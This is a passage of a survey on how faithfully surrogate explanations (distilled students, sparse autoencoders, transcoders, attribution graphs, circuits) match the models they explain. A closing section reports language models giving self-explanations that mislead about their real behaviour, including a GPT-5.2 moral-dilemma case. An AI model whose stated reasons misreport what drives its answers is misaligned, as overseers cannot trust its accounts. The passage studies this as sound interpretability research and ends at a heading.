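Training a model directly on another's outputs does not remove the problem. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) reports a case much like the home-insurance example. The images included birds, and each had a handwritten digit in the top-left corner. When the digit was perfectly correlated with the class, a student that learned only from its teacher's outputs relied mainly on the corner rather than the bird.

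The researchers found this by replacing the digit with a different one, altering the other patches in turn, and measuring the effect of each change on the student's output. A student trained with SubDistill, a method that also uses parts of the teacher's internal representation, still relied mainly on the bird.

A student can be accurate without using the same evidence as its teacher. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) compared heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each model. The student trained with SubDistill, the paper's method, matched its teacher's heatmaps much better than the other students did, including the one from the most accurate rival method. In some images of birds, only the SubDistill student still used the head and beak, as the teacher did.

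A distilled language model can also match its teacher's answer without matching its written reasoning, or the reverse. Ramesh and colleagues show a student model that reached its teacher's correct answer to an arithmetic problem by entirely different steps. In another example, the student followed the teacher's steps but calculated 28 × 4 as 56, so it got a different answer. Counting matching answers would score the first student higher, although the second is a better guide to how the teacher approached the problem.

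### What attributions can miss

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies models that reach the same decision with different attributions, and warns that this difference is not conclusive evidence that their causal mechanisms differ.

Matching attributions can also mislead. Suppose one lender approves anyone who owns a home or has home insurance, and another looks only at income. For a high earner who has both a home and insurance, removing either feature alone changes neither lender's decision, so a test that removes one feature at a time would give both features an attribution of zero for both lenders. Removing the two features together would distinguish the lenders, because only the first would then reject the applicant.

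## How is fidelity measured when a surrogate replaces parts of a language model?

Researchers with full access to a language model can test a surrogate by installing it in the model. They replace the activity of one component with the surrogate's simpler reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and compare the outputs with those of the unaltered model. This is a more direct test than comparing two models' outputs or attributions, which doesn't show how each model works inside.

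A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model updates in turn. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers try to describe the whole list as a combination of features. A feature is a pattern that is usually inactive and often stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of basketball.

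A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a list of activations into a few active features and then rebuilds the list from them. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes SAEs as reconstructing activations and transcoders as imitating what a sublayer does. A transcoder is therefore a surrogate for one component, trained by distillation. An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not the computation that produced it.

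### Loss recovered

A common score for these reconstructions is based on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts real text. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large sample of text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines "loss recovered" using the average loss of the original model, the loss with the reconstruction in place, and the loss with the component's activations set to zero.

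loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) ÷ (L_zero − L_original)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 originally, 8.0 when zeros replace the component's output, and 3.25 when the reconstruction replaces it. The score is then (8.0 − 3.25) ÷ (8.0 − 3.0), or 95%.

That score makes the copy sound nearly perfect because the bottom of the scale is a model with a part missing, which nobody would want to use. The loss rose by 0.25, so the altered model typically gives the correct token about 22% less probability than the original did. The score also depends on how much damage the removal does. The same reconstruction would score 97.5% if removing the component had raised the loss to 13.0, but 75% if removal had raised it only to 4.0.

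Some ways of removing a component do enormous damage to the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroes one layer's residual stream, the running total to which all earlier layers have added their results. The later layers then receive no information about the text, so even a crude reconstruction could undo much of the resulting increase in loss.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the clearest example of how a high score can mislead. An SAE with 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. In large models, loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can equal a large reduction in compute. The paper proposes the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss as a more natural measure than loss recovered.

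*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reports the rise in loss, which it calls splice cost, alongside the original losses of nine models. In Pythia-6.9B, SAE reconstructions raised the loss from 2.97 to 3.20. The unaltered Pythia-1.4B, a model about a fifth of the size, had a loss of 3.19, so the reconstructions eliminated the larger model's advantage. If zeroing the activations had raised the loss to 10, the loss recovered would still have been about 97%.

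Loss recovered isn't strictly a measure of fidelity either, because it compares predictions with real text instead of with the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one sentence and 25% in another, and the altered model does the reverse. Their average losses are identical, so the loss recovered is 100%, although the models disagree about both sentences. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models directly. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's, then

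KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

with the sum taken over all possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Researchers usually plot a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) fidelity score against its number of active features, since an SAE can reconstruct activations more closely if it uses more features. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, calls this curve necessary but not sufficient for judging them, because small gains on it may not lead to better features.

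### Close reconstructions from the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model built with known features. An SAE reconstructed the activations with a normalised error of 3.8%, and a transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with an error of 1%. The researchers then compared the directions of the learned and true features using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated directions.

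The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, or angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. The transcoder's features were therefore far from exact, and the SAE's would give a reader a distorted idea of the model's parts despite the low error. The paper's explanation for the difference is that an SAE can learn features that are convenient for rebuilding a list of numbers, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does with its inputs.

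### Replacing every MLP at once

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs together with a cross-layer transcoder. They studied a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature in the transcoder reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained the transcoder to minimise the squared difference from the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for using too many features.

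Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". It keeps the original attention components, so only some of the computation becomes readable. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement and original models had the same most likely next token for about 50% of test prompts.

The researchers calculated that figure using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score. Because the researchers also left out the original model's mistakes, the score doesn't measure whether the replacement model copies them.

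Scores on other prompts can be much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the top token of the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original's 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The paper concludes that poor transcoders were not the reason it found no circuit for one ability in that model. The agreement makes a gross failure of the transcoders unlikely, but a replacement model could produce the same tokens through different computations.

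Errors also build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier errors have already changed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways of testing for this:

- replace one MLP and leave the others alone;
- replace all the MLPs, but give each replacement the input that the original MLP received;
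- replace all the MLPs and let each error affect the later layers.

A reconstruction that exactly copied each MLP's computation would score about equally well on all three tests. A large gap between a reconstruction's scores is therefore a sign that it may be unfaithful, and one score alone could not provide that sign.

### Why the version for one prompt always matches

Agreement on half the prompts isn't enough for someone who wants to explain a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, then fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their recorded values. Finally, they add an error term to the transcoder's output at every token and layer. If y is the recorded MLP output and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction, the error term is y − ŷ, so

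ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But ŷ cancels out, so this would happen with any transcoder, including one with random features, and the agreement is no evidence that the transcoder is good.

To see the problem, suppose the original model computes x² from a single input x, the "prompt" is x = 3, and three different surrogates each receive an error term that corrects their output to 9 at that input.

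| Surrogate | Output at x = 3 | Error term | Corrected output at x = 3 | Corrected output at x = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5x | 15 | −6 | 9 | 14 |
| −x | −3 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| always 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three surrogates match the original at x = 3. At x = 4, where the original gives 16, the error terms stay the same and the surrogates give different outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve around one point, where the approximation matches the curve exactly at that point and diverges from it further away.

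The readable part of an explanation can also depend heavily on the error terms, which nobody has interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits of SAE features in which removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

### Scoring the share that features explain

Since output agreement is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the computation passes through features instead of error terms. They draw each local replacement model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its weighted links show how strongly one node directly affects another. Error nodes have no inputs, so influence can't be traced back past them.

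*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives concise definitions of the two scores in use:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight on those that affect the output more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node.

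Suppose an output receives 60% of its influence from feature A, 30% from feature B and 10% from an error node. Feature A receives half of its input from tokens and half from an error node, while feature B receives all of its input from tokens. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 60%. The non-error shares are 90% for the output, 50% for A and 100% for B. The completeness score is their average, weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, which is 79%.

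The replacement score is stricter than completeness because a single error node disqualifies the whole path that passes through it. If 10% of the input at every step came from error nodes, completeness would be 90% regardless of path length, but the replacement score would be 81% for two-step paths and 66% for four-step paths.

For one prompt, about how to contact a patent examiner, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Both graphs were scored after their least influential nodes were removed, and the removed nodes count as errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reached about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

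As with surrogate trees, pruning a graph to make it smaller also makes it less complete. On a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting cut it to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues discuss even smaller diagrams in the text, but don't score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

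More recent work shows that the replacement score should be reported with the number of active features. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one of the four transcoders had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a graph made from all of a model's original neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it leaves nothing out, though such a graph would be far too large to read.

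Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder they tested did much better than a model's own neurons with the weaker activations removed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also found an advantage for the Gemma Scope transcoders when 10 to 100 units were active, but not for TopK transcoders, so the advantage seems to depend on which transcoder is used.

### Changing features in the original model

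A high replacement score shows that features carry most of the influence in the graph, but the graph describes the local replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the resulting explanation is primarily about the replacement model, and applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues change features' contributions inside the original model and observe how it behaves. This test is partly independent of the replacement model because the the result comes from the original model, even though the features come from the transcoder.

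One graph described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with some features working out the last digit of the answer and others estimating its size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. The model would get an 8 by adding 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

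A broader test on 20 prompts removed each feature in turn and measured how the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graphs and the measured effects was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic because, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on the same weights in the graph and in the experiment. The more meaningful test is whether the graph predicts the indirect effects.

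They also made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original, then compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on nearby layers than for its effects many layers later.

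Larger transcoders matched the original model's top token more often, but their responses to changes seemed slightly less faithful in direction and had larger errors in size. Researchers who chose a transcoder by output agreement alone might have picked one that was worse at predicting the effects of an intervention.

The tests in the individual case studies are easier to pass than these broad tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output. They call this validation very coarse.

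### Fewer steps than the original

Cross-layer features shorten the paths in a graph because one feature can contribute to many layers. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. In another version of the graph comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

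The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph didn't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a small logical model whose real computation was known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Suppose a model first works out whether two conditions both hold, and a later layer uses the answer. Early features in the transcoder could write their contributions directly to the later layer, so the explanation would omit the intermediate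 answer. The researchers found that the usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because skipping a step may require fewer features.

The fault would not necessarily lower the replacement score and could even raise it, because shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error node. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which came out of a one-week project, found that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. At least one of them is wrong in those cases, but the comparison does not show which.

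Another approach breaks up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that its method for this balanced fidelity and simplicity better than either kind of transcoder. But the paper notes that this advantage may partly come from training the method to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer, and it includes further experiments that use the same training target for all of them.

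### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A replacement can also work well on the kind of text that researchers used to build it and fail on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying attention. An attention head decides which earlier token to read by comparing a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with a list for each earlier token, the key. They tried three simplifications:

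- They reduced the keys and queries to a few dimensions that captured most of the variation (singular value decomposition, or SVD).
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several.

The dimensions and clusters came from 1,000 training sequences. The last simplification used no data.

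Their first models learned an artificial language of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the sequence. The researchers trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences and tested them on arrangements seen in training, on new arrangements, and on deeper nesting.

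With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model differed from it considerably. Someone relying on the simplified model would have concluded that the original had learned a less general rule than it had.

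Giving all the attention to one token led to the opposite mistake, an overestimate of how well the original would handle deeper nesting. The simplified model was faithful on familiar and new arrangements, but at greater depths it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time with SVD. They compared the simplified and original models' predictions only where the original was correct. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. That head appeared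 to find an earlier use of the name and copy what followed. But agreement was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar input doesn't always reduce agreement.

This is probably because SVD keeps whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what the model needs on harder inputs. In the bracket models, the simplified keys and queries seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and to lose finer distinctions between depths. Adding unfamiliar examples to the data used for simplification might help, but SVD could still drop a weakly represented feature. These models were very small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

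Ameisen and colleagues found a related failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The error nodes at least made the failure visible, whereas Friedman and colleagues' simplified models had no such indicator.

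### Circuits and what replaces the rest of the model

Researchers also explain language models by picking out a circuit, a subset of the model's own components that performs some task. They test the circuit by disabling (ablating) all the other components and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit then serves as a simplified model made from the original's parts. This test measures fidelity, though the literature calls the result "faithfulness".

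Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how far these scores depend on the test. Their main example was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer "Mary" to "John":

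score = (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") ÷ (the same difference in the full model)

The scores for the names are logits, taken before the model converts them into probabilities. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They replaced the activity of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three different names, so that the average contained no information about the right answer.

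Miller and colleagues varied three choices in this test:

- Disabling the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activity with a value from one other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for components but not for connections.
- Disabling components at every token, instead of only at the positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, also gave lower scores.

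Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. A score below 0% means the circuit preferred the wrong name. The version that most closely matched Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, which specified both connections and token positions, had a median score well over 100%. A circuit that scores 150% differs from the full model by as much as one that scores 50%, so a score above 100% isn't a sign of extra fidelity.

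The fidelity score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 in one sentence and 0.5 in another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the average preferences, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, so a good average partly reflected errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

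They traced the underlying problem using a tiny model that other researchers had built by hand, so its algorithm was known. For each character in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Replacing that connection's activity with its value from another string therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting the activity to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection seem essential.

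Three automatic methods for finding circuits had apparently failed on this model. They had looked for connections that mattered when their activity was replaced with activity from another string, but the answer key listed connections that mattered when their activity was set to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the matching answer key and made all three methods test individual connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

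Different circuits can be correct because each way of disabling the rest of the model tests a different task. In the sentence about John and Mary, setting other components to zero tests whether the circuit includes whatever makes the model predict a name next. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model determines which name to predict. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't call a circuit the best one for a set of prompts until they specify how they will disable the rest of the model.

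## Must a good explanation agree with the model?

Researchers who measure fidelity, whether for a decision tree or for a transcoder inside a language model, assume that an explanation should agree with the model it explains. Some critics of this assumption argue that no surrogate agrees closely enough to deserve trust, and others argue that a surrogate can teach people something even where it is false.

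### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on surrogates when a model helps decide who gets bail, parole or medical treatment. She writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because a surrogate that always agreed with the original model would equal it, and people could use the surrogate instead. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

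Rudin considers 90% agreement inadequate because, if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, nobody can trust the explanations or the model behind them. But anyone who can run both the surrogate and the original model can check whether their outputs agree on a given case.

Running both models doesn't show whether they use the same features, which Rudin thinks is the more important problem. Her example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS. It depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so the linear model may have given weight to race to compensate for non-linear effects it couldn't represent. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

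In claiming that a perfect surrogate would equal the original, she overlooks the difference between what a model computes and how it computes it. Suppose a network with 10,000 weights has learned to approve every applicant who earns more than $30,000 and reject everyone else. A one-line rule would match its decisions perfectly, though the network would still be unreadable. A simple surrogate can therefore match a needlessly complex model, so not every explanation has to be wrong.

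Rudin's practical conclusion still holds in this example, which may even strengthen it. A lender who knew the rule always matched the network could use the rule instead from then on. However, the lender would need the network to establish the match, and could rarely check every input, since just twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. The lender would also still have to explain the decisions the network had already made.

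The argument doesn't work for local surrogates. A formula can match the model perfectly for applicants similar to one person and be useless for everyone else, so the lender couldn't replace the model with it.

### Can readable models take over?

Rudin's advice is practical only if readable models are accurate enough. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, but a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts it equally well.

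This is good evidence about risk scores but weaker evidence about images and text, although Rudin argues that designers can make vision models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that many developers see a significant advantage for deep networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Surrogates are meant for tasks like these, where switching to a readable model would reduce accuracy.

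Many people who need an explanation have no say in which model is used. A defendant can't replace COMPAS, and neither can an auditor who has only past scores. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping their models secret, and she sees policy as the only remedy. It may be sensible to advise a court to choose a different model next time, but that doesn't explain a score the court has already used.

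Readable models also need testing, because "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Researchers had described attention in language models as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether it showed what the models relied on.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge reading a recidivism score. They think people can't assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because that would require understanding the model well enough not to need one.

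They also point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Half of this assumption is enough to count low fidelity against an explanation's faithfulness, because if a surrogate's predictions differ from the model's, its reasoning must differ too. The other half, that matching predictions imply matching reasoning, is false, as Craven's three rules show, so high fidelity can't establish faithfulness.

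Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it fails. They think researchers should stop collecting such counterexamples and instead ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. They leave the formal definition of degrees of faithfulness to future work.

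A graded standard would need a scale for differences in reasoning, which are much harder to count than differences in output. The replacement score for attribution graphs is one attempt at such a scale, but it applies only to that kind of explanation. The standard would also need a stated set of inputs and a minimum grade for each use, with evidence that explanations above the minimum are good enough for that use. An explanation with half the grade does not necessarily bring half the benefit, as Baer and colleagues found with partly correct heatmaps.

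Readers would also need the grade for their own case, since an average over all cases might not apply to them. Johansson and colleagues' intervals for each leaf of a tree come close to providing this, but they measure agreement in outputs rather than in reasoning.

### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the reader of a surrogate also needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody has checked. To a reader without this knowledge, they say, a local surrogate is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading.

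Fleisher uses the same comparison to defend surrogates. He answers the objection that a surrogate offers a rationalisation instead of real understanding, because it works differently from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs. He accepts both facts and even agrees with Rudin that a perfect surrogate would remove the need for the original. But he denies that imperfection prevents understanding, because scientists learn from models they know to be false.

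His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation and not just a mistake:

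- It makes the model simple enough to understand.
- It flags what doesn't matter, often by giving it an obviously false value such as zero.
- It directs attention to the pattern that people want to know about.

Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME. Its formulas are simple, it greys out the parts of an image that hardly matter, and it concentrates on small changes, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to make. He doesn't claim that these signs are enough, since a bad model can be simple too. The surrogate must also predict the original model's behaviour well.

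Mittelstadt and colleagues are closer to Fleisher's position than he suggests when he says they draw the opposite conclusion. Both positions depend on what readers know. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that a local surrogate can explain a model if readers understand the surrogate's limits, and Fleisher notes that physicists know the limits of the gas law well.

The comparison is therefore weakest on flagging. A physicist who sees the interactions between molecules set to zero knows that the value is false. A loan applicant whose explanation doesn't mention debt has no reason to suspect that the model uses it. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study apparently assumed that the model ignored race because the explanation didn't mention it.

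### When is a falsehood harmless?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives an example of a harmful idealisation. To save computing time, a model from the Dutch health institute RIVM treated nitrogen pollution from roads as if it spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. The simplification was harmful because it distorted the comparison people wanted to make between roads and farms. Falsehood alone can't explain the harm, since the gas law is also false.

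Sullivan also objects that Fleisher describes what LIME aims to do without testing whether it succeeds. She proposes three possible tests:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- *Elimination*: the model's decision stays the same when someone removes any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob*: one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

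LIME and SHAP fail the first test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that carries out the second test, although Han and colleagues came close when they altered the features ranked as unimportant. A full elimination test would be far more demanding, because ten supposedly irrelevant features can be removed in 1,023 different combinations.

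Even a surrogate that passes the elimination test can mislead. For example, a lender's model might approve people who earn more than $30,000 unless their debts exceed twice their income, while a surrogate mentions only income.

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Model's decision | Decision with no debts | Decision with $2,000 more debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $25,000 | $5,000 | reject | reject | reject |
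| B | $40,000 | $79,000 | approve | approve | reject |

The surrogate matches the model's decision for both applicants, and removing their debts changes neither decision. For applicant A, the surrogate's omission of debt is harmless because no change in debt would lead to approval. But applicant B could borrow another $2,000, reapply and be surprised by a rejection. A falsehood in an explanation is harmless only if the explanation still predicts the model's decisions under the changes the reader cares about.

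Applicant B couldn't discover the problem by studying the surrogate. Someone with access to the model would have to raise and lower the debts and report the result, perhaps by adding that the explanation holds while debts stay below $80,000. That sentence would provide what Mittelstadt and colleagues ask for, and it is much shorter than a description of the whole model.

### Predicting what the model will do

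Some philosophers would judge an explanation by its effect on its audience. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that efforts to explain models lack a well-defined goal until researchers say what it means for someone to understand a model. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that understanding be defined through certain human abilities.

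One ability researchers can measure is simulation, or predicting the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Changing the input matters because an explanation that only reveals the original output would not help people predict the new one. Researchers also need a baseline of predictions made without the explanation, since people can often guess what a model will do.

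Simulation is closely related to fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation as a way to apply fidelity to explanations, such as heatmaps, that can't make predictions themselves. In effect, the reader becomes the surrogate, and the score is how often the reader agrees with the model. Information that readers can't use doesn't raise this score, though it can raise ordinary fidelity.

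In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran early human tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's behavior. They tested five methods, including LIME and anchors, on text and tables, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's classifications of tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped in counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

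### Language models that explain themselves

Recent experiments apply the test to the reasons that language models give for their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected such explanations from 18 models on seven datasets about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They then changed up to two facts in a case, for example a patient's age and blood pressure, by choosing a similar case from the same dataset. Five other language models predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

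gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Random variation in the models' answers limits the possible gain, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, always predicting its most likely answer would have given a gain of 91%, while its explanations gave 35%.

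An explanation that improves predictions of a model's behavior doesn't necessarily describe the model's own reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain, model's own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
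| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations borrowed from other models, which had no access to the original's workings, provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on a model reporting its own reasoning, although some borrowed explanations may have been partly true because different models may reason similarly about the same case.

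Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

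### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

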